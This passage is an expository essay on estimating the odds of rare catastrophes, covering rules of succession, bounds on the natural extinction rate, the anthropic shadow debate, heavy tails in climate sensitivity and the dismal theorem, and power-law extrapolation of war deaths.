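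A more serious weakness is that all these formulas treat the years as alike. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one in three was right, that year alone carried as much risk as 81 years at 0.4% each. A count of years without nuclear use treats 1962 like any other year, so it leaves out most of what historians know about how close the world came to nuclear war. The count also covers any use of a nuclear weapon, including a single small one, and most such uses would be far less destructive than an all-out war.

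### The start of a record

With no trials, Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' rule both give a probability of 1/2. In *Lecture 5* of a forecasting course at Berkeley, Steinhardt (2024) asks whether anyone should have thought it 50% likely that George Washington would resign as president. He suggests about 25% instead. If the probability before any trials is p, he suggests an estimate of 1/(n + 1/p) after n trials without the event. With p at 25%, this becomes 1/(n + 4), which gives a 20% chance that John Adams, the second president, would resign.

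*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops this into a general method. Davidson forecasts when the first AGI will arrive, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Researchers had been trying since 1956, and by the end of 2020 they had failed for 64 years. Given that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success by 2036 at 20%. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% if applied to months instead of years. Ambitious research projects don't usually succeed that fast, and a prior that starts out so optimistic still gives too high a probability after 64 years of failure.

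A semi-informative prior replaces the 50% with a value that the forecaster has to defend. It needs four inputs:

- the date when trials began
- what counts as a trial
- the probability of success on the first trial, written as 1/N
- the number of virtual successes, v

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule, and N = 2 and v = ½ gives Jeffreys'. A smaller v makes the estimate fall faster as failures accumulate. With v = 1, the forecaster initially believes that success is as likely as not within the first N − 1 trials.

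Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from several reference classes, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year. A value of 1 in 300, with one virtual success, gives 4% by 2036. Defining trials by research effort or computing power raises the estimate by a factor of two to four, because both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain more trials than past years. Davidson's overall figure was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Davidson deliberately left out how close existing systems are to the goal, so anyone using the method today would have to update heavily on what AI systems have since learned to do.

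Applying the same formula to nuclear weapons, with one virtual success, shows how much the starting value still matters after 81 years:

| Chance assigned to the first year | Next year, after 81 quiet ones | Next century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.2% | 55% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1% | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.55% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 8% |

After 81 years without a catastrophe, starting estimates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 lead to nearly the same result, so starting at 50% does little harm, even though it looks foolish. A starting estimate as low as 1 in 1,000 has barely changed, because someone who expected to wait centuries wouldn't be surprised by 81 quiet years. Anyone who holds that estimate needs an argument for it from outside the record, and would have to explain why Kennedy was so worried.

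### 200,000 years without extinction

The record for natural threats to the human species is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia that are about 200,000 years old. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil records of many groups of animals fairly well. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). With t fixed at 200,000, this formula gives the likelihood of each value of μ, given that humans are still here.

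A bound comes from deciding how small a likelihood is too small to take seriously. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use two standards, both relative to a very low rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival is almost certain:

- **One in a million.** Solving e^(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶ gives μ = 13.8/200,000, or 0.000069 a year, which they round to 1 in 14,000. At any higher rate, lasting this long would have been less than a one-in-a-million piece of luck.
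- **One in ten.** Solving e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1 gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.

The second bound uses the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 10% in place of 5%, which would have given 1 in 67,000. Both bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. With one virtual event, Gamma–Poisson updating puts the chance of natural extinction at about 1 in 200,000 for the next year and 1 in 2,000 for the next century. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that the bounds also depend on the prior. Someone who strongly favoured high rates at the start could still believe, after seeing the evidence, that the rate is above 1 in 14,000.

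An older starting date tightens the bounds. Counting from the date of a Moroccan fossil, 315,000 years ago, lowers the stricter bound to about 1 in 23,000. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* 2 million years ago lowers the looser bound to 1 in 870,000. However, this last figure applies to the extinction of the whole genus, which survived while several human species died out.

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a list of causes. A catastrophe would have ended the record whether it came from an asteroid, an eruption or a process that science hasn't discovered. The bound therefore includes the probability of a natural catastrophe that happens in a way nobody has described, which adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and so on would leave out.

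The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the whole period, so it doesn't cover threats that early humans never faced. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for 81 of the 200,000 years, and over that time the same two standards exclude only annual extinction risks above about 16% and 2.8%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction. With Kennedy's odds, the extinction risk in 1962 would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the stricter bound on all natural causes together.

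Some threats are partly natural. A new disease can spread by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound still limits estimates of these threats a little. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction from natural diseases today would mean that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tighter bound for the genus is right.

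### Whether survivors can trust their own record

If humanity had died out, nobody would be left to find the evidence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past a misleading guide. It uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no observer could look back on, and claims that scientists who ignore them underestimate how often the worst disasters happen.

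The basic model used by Ćirković and colleagues has a single period, in which a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption happens with probability P and humans survive it with probability Q. Take 1,000 planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and the inhabitants survive on only 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have had an eruption, or about 9%. The true rate is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. The ratio of the true rate to the observed rate grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

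They expect the problem to affect estimates of how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and giant solar flares occur, to the extent that scientists base those estimates on traces on Earth. It hardly affects estimates of the risk from a passing black hole, since astronomers can base those on what they know about other stars.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that P is known, when real survivors have to estimate P from what they see. Thomas argues that they should trust the observed frequency because two effects cancel out. We can check this by comparing the example's two rates, 1/2 and 1/11, for a species that has lasted 11 periods and finds one eruption in its past, with Q still at 0.1.

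| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which rate it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by a factor of 281 |
| One eruption in 11 periods, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, so for someone who already knows that the species survived, even one eruption points towards a higher rate. But survival is itself strong evidence of a low rate, and this evidence, shown in the first row, outweighs the shadow. The combined factor is 72, exactly what one head in 11 tosses would give for a coin, where survival doesn't depend on the result. Q drops out because it affects both rates equally. Thomas regards the shadow argument as a form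 of base-rate neglect, because it leaves out how few of the dangerous planets have survivors.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on an effective altruism forum, makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. If one simulated the planet's history many times, observers who saw a blue sky would have a biased sample of catastrophes. But once they have the historical record, the blue sky gives them no further information about the risk.

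Ordinary survivorship bias works differently. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten centenarians whether or not the diet helped. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be impressive. The dispute is over whether humanity resembles the first group or the second.

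Thomas argues for the second by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies Earth and whose people face no risk of extinction. Jill would exist whether or not humans did, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her, and she can treat humans' survival as evidence of a low rate of catastrophes. A human scientist has the same facts about Earth as Jill. They differ only in knowing which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt.

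The argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary cases, without first considering how many observers each outcome would produce. Thomas expects others to dispute this premise. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh the fact of one's own existence, and if someone assumes from the outset that humans would last long enough to ask the question, the first row of the table disappears and the shadow returns. Thomas replies that nobody knows this from the outset, because people learned how long humanity has lasted from fossils and geology, and they can use that discovery like any other. That seems right, and it also applies to events that nobody could survive. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, one should conclude that heads is rare, even if heads would have killed the person tossing it.

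Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this worry. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record, and they recalculated the likelihoods assuming that humanity would reach it. If the step occurs by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small even when the step is extremely improbable. The stricter bound rises by a factor of 1.2, to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The correction is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for the step to occur. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would have done so very early, and those scientists would look back on a record of about 1,000 years instead of 200,000.

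The bound fails only if science always takes a fixed or nearly fixed time to develop. If it takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that develops it will have survived for 200,000 years, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because so much in biology and culture depends on chance. They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing can't have been close to fixed.

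Thomas argues that the correction was unnecessary. The recalculated likelihood assumes that humans became observers at some point, but that fact is also evidence, since a species has to survive long enough to become observers. Including it gives the original e^(−μt), multiplied by the probability that a surviving species would have become observers by now. That probability doesn't depend on the rate of natural extinction, so it cancels out when comparing rates, and the original bounds stand even if science takes a fixed time to develop. The two analyses therefore give nearly the same results in the likely cases, although they disagree completely about an extreme one.

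The anthropic shadow doesn't affect all the evidence. The extinction of another mammal species wouldn't have stopped humans from evolving, and the highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. There have been eighteen mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may occur as often as every 17,000 years, which would exceed the looser bound if each threatened to wipe out humanity. But most great apes show no sign of a population collapse around the time of the largest recent one, 74,000 years ago, so humans probably didn't survive it by luck.

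For nuclear weapons, the anthropic shadow would make little difference even if Ćirković and colleagues were right, because most wars in which someone used a nuclear weapon would leave people alive to remember them. If nine in ten did, Ćirković and colleagues' formula would raise the estimated risk by at most 11%, far less than the factor of two between the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates.

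## Choosing the shape of the tail

The methods in the previous section estimate how often an event happens, but when outcomes vary in size, an analyst also has to choose the shape of the tail. Economists and climate scientists have argued for almost twenty years about this choice for climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and stays there. Their evidence is fairly good near the centre of the distribution and poor at the top, which makes the choice of tail unusually easy to study.

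### Three families of tails

Most analysts choose among three families. In a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density at x is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²)

Normal distributions tend to arise when many small, independent effects add up. The exponent in the normal density contains the square of the distance from the mean, so each further step out reduces the probability by a larger factor. The chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 44. For four standard deviations it is 1 in 32,000, and for eight it is about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion.

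When independent effects multiply instead, the logarithm of the outcome is roughly normal and the outcome itself is lognormal. Its density is proportional to

(1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²)

where μ and σ now describe ln x. Distances in this formula are ratios. With σ = 0.69, for example, doubling the outcome moves it one standard deviation.

A Pareto distribution has a smallest possible value b and a tail index a, and above b

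P(X > x) = (b/x)^a

With a Pareto tail, every doubling of x divides the probability of exceeding x by 2^a, however large x already is. Far enough out, this tail is much heavier than the lognormal's, and some economists reserve "fat-tailed" for tails like it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a structural reason to expect such tails in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Local shocks average out when the parts of a system are independent, but when the parts depend on each other, one failure can set off others, and a single financial crisis or pandemic can do more harm than all the earlier ones combined.

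### The same centre with different tails

In January 2018 the climate scientist Peter Cox and two colleagues published a best estimate of 2.8°C for climate sensitivity in *Nature*, with a 66% chance that it lies between 2.2 and 3.4°C and less than a 1% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. Weitzman and Wagner replied in *Potentially large equilibrium climate sensitivity tail uncertainty*. They accepted the 66% interval and examined how much the 1% figure depended on assuming that the errors were close to normal. They fitted a normal, a lognormal and a Pareto distribution, each with a median of 2.8°C and a 66% chance of falling in that interval. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C was 0.34% for the normal, 1.82% for the lognormal and 13.95% for the Pareto.

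Those results are easy to check and to extend:

| Family | Fitted values | Above 3.4°C | Above 4.5°C | Above 6°C | Above 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | μ = 2.8, σ = 0.629 | 17% | 0.34% | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Lognormal | μ = ln 2.8, σ = 0.227 | 20% | 1.8% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 100 million |
| Pareto | b = 2.16, a = 2.69 | 30% | 14% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 61 |

(Weitzman and Wagner print the lognormal's σ as 3.04, which isn't on the log scale that the formula needs. A value of 0.227 reproduces their answer.)

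Better evidence about the centre would do little to help scientists choose between the first two rows. The middle half of the normal curve runs from 2.38 to 3.22°C and that of the lognormal from 2.40 to 3.26°C, and no one can measure climate sensitivity to within a few hundredths of a degree. Yet their probabilities differ by a factor of five above 4.5°C and by a factor of more than 2,000 above 6°C. Scientists also can't collect a sample of climate sensitivities, because the Earth has only one. The curve describes what they believe about a single unknown number, so its tail is largely an assumption.

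The Pareto figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. The fitted curve assigns no probability below 2.16°C and 30% above 3.4°C, compared with the normal's 17%, so it already differs from the others near the centre. If a Pareto tail with the same index starts at 3.4°C, with 17% of the probability above that point, the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is 8%, still more than twenty times the normal's figure. Weitzman and Wagner treat the normal and the Pareto as opposite extremes and prefer the lognormal as a compromise.

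### Why an uncertain spread fattens the tail

An analyst who starts with a normal distribution can still end up with a heavy tail, because the analyst rarely knows its standard deviation. Suppose an outcome is normal with a mean of 0, and the analyst is 90% sure that σ is 1 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 3. The probability of exceeding any threshold is the weighted average of the two curves' probabilities:

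| Threshold | If σ is 1 | Weighted average | Share due to σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 55% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.2% | over 99.999% |

The less likely curve hardly matters near the centre, but it accounts for nearly all the probability far out, where cutting its weight from 10% to 1% only divides the tail probability by ten. The same happens when the curves come from different families. Someone who is 99% sure of the normal curve for climate sensitivity, and gives 1% to the Pareto, should put the chance of more than 6°C at about 1 in 1,600. That is about 3,600 times the chance under the normal curve alone, and almost all of it comes from the Pareto.

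A mixture of two normal curves is still thin-tailed if one goes far enough out, because the wider curve is normal too. The tail becomes truly heavy when the analyst can't put an upper limit on σ and has to learn it from data. With a known mean of 0, n observations with an estimated spread of s, and the usual prior proportional to 1/σ, averaging over σ turns the normal into a Student t distribution, whose density at y is proportional to

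(1 + y²/ns²)^(−(n+1)/2)

For large y, this behaves like a Pareto distribution with tail index n. The chance that the next observation lies more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3,700 after 10 observations and 1 in 86,000 after 30. If σ were known exactly, it would be 1 in 3.5 million. The tail gets thinner with more data, but it stays heavier than a normal tail for any finite n.

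Feedback can fatten a tail as well. Without any feedback, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warming has effects, such as melting ice, that cause more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further g degrees, where g is less than 1, the total is 1.2 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 1.2/(1 − g) degrees. That is 3°C if g is 0.6, 6°C if g is 0.8, and 12°C if g is 0.9. A symmetric bell curve for g therefore produces a lopsided curve for temperature, with a long upper tail.

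The economist Martin Weitzman relied on this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008). He added an estimated 0.067 to g to account for greenhouse gases that warming releases from soils and other stores. This small addition raised a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C and one of 10°C to 22.6°C.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's article is best known for the dismal theorem, which combines a heavy tail with an economist's measure of how bad it is to be poor. The argument has five steps.

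1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, after climate damage. Suppose that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much to someone with half of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to someone with 1% of it.
2. Write C as e^Y, so that Y measures growth and a large negative Y is a disaster. An extra unit is then worth e^(−ηY). The average of this over all possible futures shows how much people today should give up to provide one more unit with certainty in the future.
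3. If Y is normal with a known mean m and standard deviation s, the average is exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite.
4. Nobody knows s. Learning it from a finite amount of evidence turns the normal into a Student t, whose lower tail shrinks only as a power of Y.
5. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, which is faster than any power can shrink. The average is infinite.

The formal theorem avoids a literal infinity by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption. This level depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, and the average grows without limit as that amount rises. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis based on the middle of the distribution could be badly misleading. To show that this mattered in practice, he used 22 published studies to estimate a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C.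 After adding the extra feedback, he assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these numbers "wildly-uncertain".

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected first to how Weitzman's theorem values consumption near zero. If deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's formula implies that people should pay it however small the chance of an impact, even 1 in 10²⁰. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive, so the value of avoiding zero consumption must be very large but finite.

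Heavy tails alone also don't make the average in step 2 infinite. If the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k, the average is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. Nordhaus looked for evidence on k in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, which included falls in output of more than 50% caused by wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices. For a round value of k = 3, the average becomes infinite only if η is at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

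This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus's estimates of k range from about 2.3 to 4.5, and the lowest values come from the worst disasters. A k of 2.3 would lower the threshold for η to 3.3, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 given by Pindyck (2010) in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. Also, a collapsing country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which the whole world can't do.

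Nordhaus's other empirical argument is that physical evidence limits climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice cores record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison of the two overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes. The result, about 11°C, can therefore serve as an upper limit. Nordhaus would cut the distribution off at about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if temperature has a limit, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the uncertainty about human welfare remains practically unbounded.

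Pindyck shows most clearly what happens once extra consumption has a maximum value. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed exponential curve with a heavy-tailed Pareto curve, and each gives a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The value of an extra unit rises with temperature up to some point and then stays the same. His formulas with η = 2 give these averages, where 1 is the value without warming:

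| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin tail justifies more spending on prevention because it puts more probability on moderate temperatures, where most of the harm then occurs. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is heavy or thin gives little guidance on policy by itself. He adds that if there is a real chance of a catastrophe that people can avert, they should act either way.

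The table also supports Weitzman. In the heavy-tailed column, the answer triples when the limit rises from 20°C to 100°C, and nothing in economics determines where the limit belongs. Weitzman had made the same point about the value of civilisation in his own model. The critics have shown that the infinity comes from a questionable assumption about welfare, but they haven't refuted step 4, which concerns only probability and holds however bad people think a catastrophe would be. Nordhaus does question whether Weitzman's statistical model fits the way scientists learn, since they use physical theory as well as samples, and theory may limit the spread in a way that a sample can't.

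### Tails that come from the prior

Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman for averaging the upper 5% limits of the 22 studies. If the studies have partly independent evidence, one should combine the evidence first and then find the limit. For example, averaging the limits of a study with 10 observations and another with 10,000 gives a figure more than ten times too high.

A deeper problem is that the studies need a prior to turn temperature records into probabilities. Annan and Hargreaves (2020) report in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* that most studies with an explicit prior used a uniform one, which spreads belief evenly over all values of climate sensitivity, usually up to 10°C. Researchers often defended this choice as an expression of ignorance. But climate sensitivity is about 3.7/λ, where λ is the extra heat that the Earth loses to space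 for each degree of warming, and one could just as well claim ignorance by spreading belief evenly over λ. This is the partition problem again, and the choice of variable determines the tail of the resulting distribution.

Suppose that scientists measure λ as 1.23 with a standard error of 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they imply a plausible sensitivity of about 3°C. Annan and Hargreaves consider the two uniform priors, and also a half-Cauchy prior, a heavy-tailed curve that declines steadily from zero and has half its probability above 5°C. Combining each of them with the measurement gives:

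| Prior | Above 4.5°C before the measurement | Above 4.5°C after it | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in sensitivity, up to 10°C | 57% | 23% | 6.8°C |
| Half-Cauchy | 53% | 16% | 5.9°C |
| Uniform in λ, over the same numerical range | 5% | 8% | 5.0°C |

Every row uses the same measurement, but the final probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is three times as high under the first prior as under the last, because the measurement can't easily distinguish between high sensitivities. The value of λ is 0.53 at 7°C and 0.37 at 10°C, a difference well within the standard error. Where the evidence is this weak, the posterior mostly reproduces the prior. Raising the cut-off from 10°C to 20°C also moves the upper limit in the first row from 6.8 to 7.8°C.

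Researchers can adopt a uniform prior without noticing. Annan and Hargreaves imagine someone who drops a stone from head height and times the fall with a stopwatch at 0.60 seconds, with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. Treating the measurement and its error as a probability distribution for the true time gives a 16% chance that the person is less than 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance that they are over 3.5 metres tall. The stopwatch is too imprecise to add anything to what everyone knows about human height. Anyone who reads the measurement as a distribution is assuming that all heights were equally plausible beforehand.

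In an earlier analysis, the same two researchers replaced the uniform prior with priors they considered reasonable, and the 95% upper limit for climate sensitivity fell to about 4°C. Weitzman's 5% chance of more than 7°C looks much too high by that standard. If the studies he averaged used uniform priors, part of his tail came from that convention rather than from evidence of danger.

Annan and Hargreaves object to flat priors, but their objection doesn't show that the tail is thin. They like the half-Cauchy partly because it doesn't rule out high values. The uniform prior exaggerates the chance of 7°C and gives zero probability to anything beyond its cut-off, including 11°C. Weitzman wrote that where experience runs out, people have to depend on a prior more than they would like. Both sides therefore accept that the prior largely determines the tail, but they disagree about which priors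 are reasonable.

### Where climate sensitivity stands now

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, narrowed its "likely" range for climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4.0°C and gave a "very likely" range of 2.0 to 5.0°C. It relied heavily on a 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which combined several lines of evidence. On the website Skeptical Science, Sherwood and colleagues put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 6–18%. Cox and colleagues had put it at less than 1% in 2018.

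*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), which Cox also co-wrote, describes equilibrium climate sensitivity as still actively debated. It cites a 2024 study that estimates 2.2°C, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.0°C, and a 2025 study led by the climate scientist James Hansen that argues for 4.5°C. Much of the disagreement concerns aerosols, airborne particles that have offset some of the warming by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. When Boardman and colleagues added the record-breaking warm years of 2023 and 2024, their own estimate of a related short-term measure rose only slightly.

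Some of the published ranges are surely too narrow. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) describes a 2024 study that weighted climate models by their consistency with one another and estimated climate sensitivity at 3.3°C, with a 95% interval of 3.18 to 3.44°C. That interval doesn't overlap with the range of 1.6 to 3.0°C from the same year. At least one method must leave out an important source of error, and a tail calculated from its stated interval would be far too thin.

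More years of data will help least with the upper tail. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, simulated temperature and ocean measurements up to 2100 and calculated how much scientists would learn from them about climate sensitivity. If the true value is low, the central estimate is within 7% of it by 2100, and the 90% probability range is 1.2°C wide. If the true value is about 5°C, the estimate is off by 16% and the range is 2.9°C wide. Most of the warming this century comes from the fast response of the climate, whereas high sensitivities depend on the slow response of the deep ocean, which may take centuries to appear.

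### How heavy-tailed priors respond to surprises

A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to extreme outcomes, and it also changes how an analyst learns. Suppose that two people both expect a quantity to be near 0. One has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a Cauchy prior, which is a Student t with one degree of freedom, with a scale of 1. Both then see the same measurement, whose error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their new average estimates are:

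| Measurement | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 |

After an unsurprising measurement, the two people nearly agree. After a measurement of 10, the person with the normal prior settles on 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. This is strange, because 5 is five standard deviations from both the center of the prior and the measurement. The person with the Cauchy prior concludes that the prior expectation was wrong and moves almost all the way to 10.

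The reason is the slope of each prior. A normal prior pulls the estimate towards 0 by an amount proportional to its distance from 0, so here it always halves the measurement. The Cauchy prior pulls a large measurement x back by only about 2/x, which approaches 0 as x grows.

When two sources of information conflict, normal models usually settle on a compromise that contradicts both. Heavy-tailed models typically favour one source, and wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict becomes more extreme. Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this kind of behaviour in 1973, and O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of results on it in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They warn that the proofs cover fairly simple models and don't yet extend to the complex ones that statisticians routinely use.

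When a prior centered on 0 conflicts with a measurement of 10, the estimate stays closer to the source with the lighter tail. If the prior is normal and the measurement error is Cauchy, the estimate stays near 0, because the analyst concludes that the instrument failed. If both are Cauchy, the posterior has two peaks, near 0 and near 10. Two peaks are often the most accurate description of a shocking result, because either the old view or the new evidence is badly wrong and nobody yet knows which.

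A thin-tailed prior makes a catastrophe look almost impossible, then leads the analyst to discount the first strong sign of one. If the analyst instead uses a heavy-tailed prior but assumes that errors in the evidence are thin-tailed, one faulty measurement can overturn a well-founded belief. An analyst should therefore allow for large errors in both the prior and the evidence.

### Choosing a tail and testing it

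The choice should start with how the outcome grows. If it is a sum of many independent contributions, a thin tail is reasonable. Factors that multiply suggest a lognormal, and cascades, or feedbacks close to runaway growth, suggest something nearer a Pareto. The analyst should then look for a physical limit, such as the number of people alive when estimating deaths in a war. Any limit needs justification, which Nordhaus tried to provide with the ice cores. The 10°C cut-off in many climate studies had little justification. Doubling such a cut-off quickly shows whether it affects the answer.

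Before using any data, the analyst should also calculate the probability that the prior gives to the extreme outcome. Someone who means to start from ignorance may have assumed a 57% chance of more than 4.5°C without realizing it. If a prior meant to express the same ignorance on a different scale gives 5%, the analyst has to defend one of the scales or report both results.

The families should match the outermost points that the evidence can support, since matching them at the centre leaves the tail free. The IPCC's ranges make this possible for climate sensitivity. If the probability outside each range divides equally between the two sides, there is a 17% chance of more than 4°C and a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Here are the three families when their upper tails pass through both points:

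| Family | Above 4.5°C | Above 6°C | Above 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.7% | 1.0% | 1 in 5.8 million |
| Lognormal | 9.4% | 1.4% | 1 in 13,000 |
| Pareto | 8.9% | 1.8% | 1 in 900 |

The choice of distribution family hardly affects the probability of exceeding 4.5°C. It changes the probability of exceeding 6°C by less than a factor of two, but the probability of exceeding 10°C by a factor of more than 6,000. An analyst who accepts the IPCC's ranges can therefore put the chance of more than 6°C between 1% and 2%, but must justify a choice of family before giving a figure for 10°C.

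If a decision depends on the figure for 10°C, the analyst can give each family a weight and average the probabilities. Equal weights give 1 in 2,500. Reducing the Pareto's weight to 10% and dividing the rest equally gives 1 in 6,900. Most of the averaged probability comes from the Pareto, and the average is fairly stable as long as the Pareto has some weight. A more precise estimate of the centre would barely change the average, but evidence about how feedbacks behave in a much hotter climate could change it a lot.

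## Extrapolating from recorded disasters to unprecedented ones

Historians have recorded hundreds of wars, so an analyst can fit a curve to their death tolls and extend it to wars larger than any so far. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law (a Pareto tail).

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data, a widely used list that counts battle deaths and leaves out civilian deaths. The tests rejected neither claim.

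### From 95 wars to a war that kills everyone

The extrapolation takes five steps.

1. Choose a threshold above which the curve should hold. Clauset's method picked 7,061 deaths, which keeps 51 of the 95 wars. A lower threshold would let in small wars that follow a different curve, and a much higher one would leave too few wars to fit.
2. Fit the tail index. Divide the size of each remaining war by the threshold and take the logarithm. The index is one divided by the average of these logarithms. Here it is 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.
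3. Extend the curve. The chance that a war exceeds size x is 51/95 × (7,061/x)^0.53.
4. Multiply by the event rate. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 times a century.
5. Stop at the cap. No war can kill more people than are alive, which is about 8 billion.

| Battle deaths of at least | Chance per war | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1 in 114 | 37% |
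| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7% |

Clauset gets 43% for the first row. In a 2018 Nautilus interview, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths at 1,339 years, almost the same as the formula gives. The range ran from under 400 years to about 11,000, and he warned against using such figures as predictions.

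The last row is even less certain. Moving the index by one standard error changes the 1.7% to 0.7% or 4.5%. The row also counts only battle deaths. If half of the dead were civilians, 4 billion battle deaths would mean that everyone had died, and the figure would rise to 2.5%.

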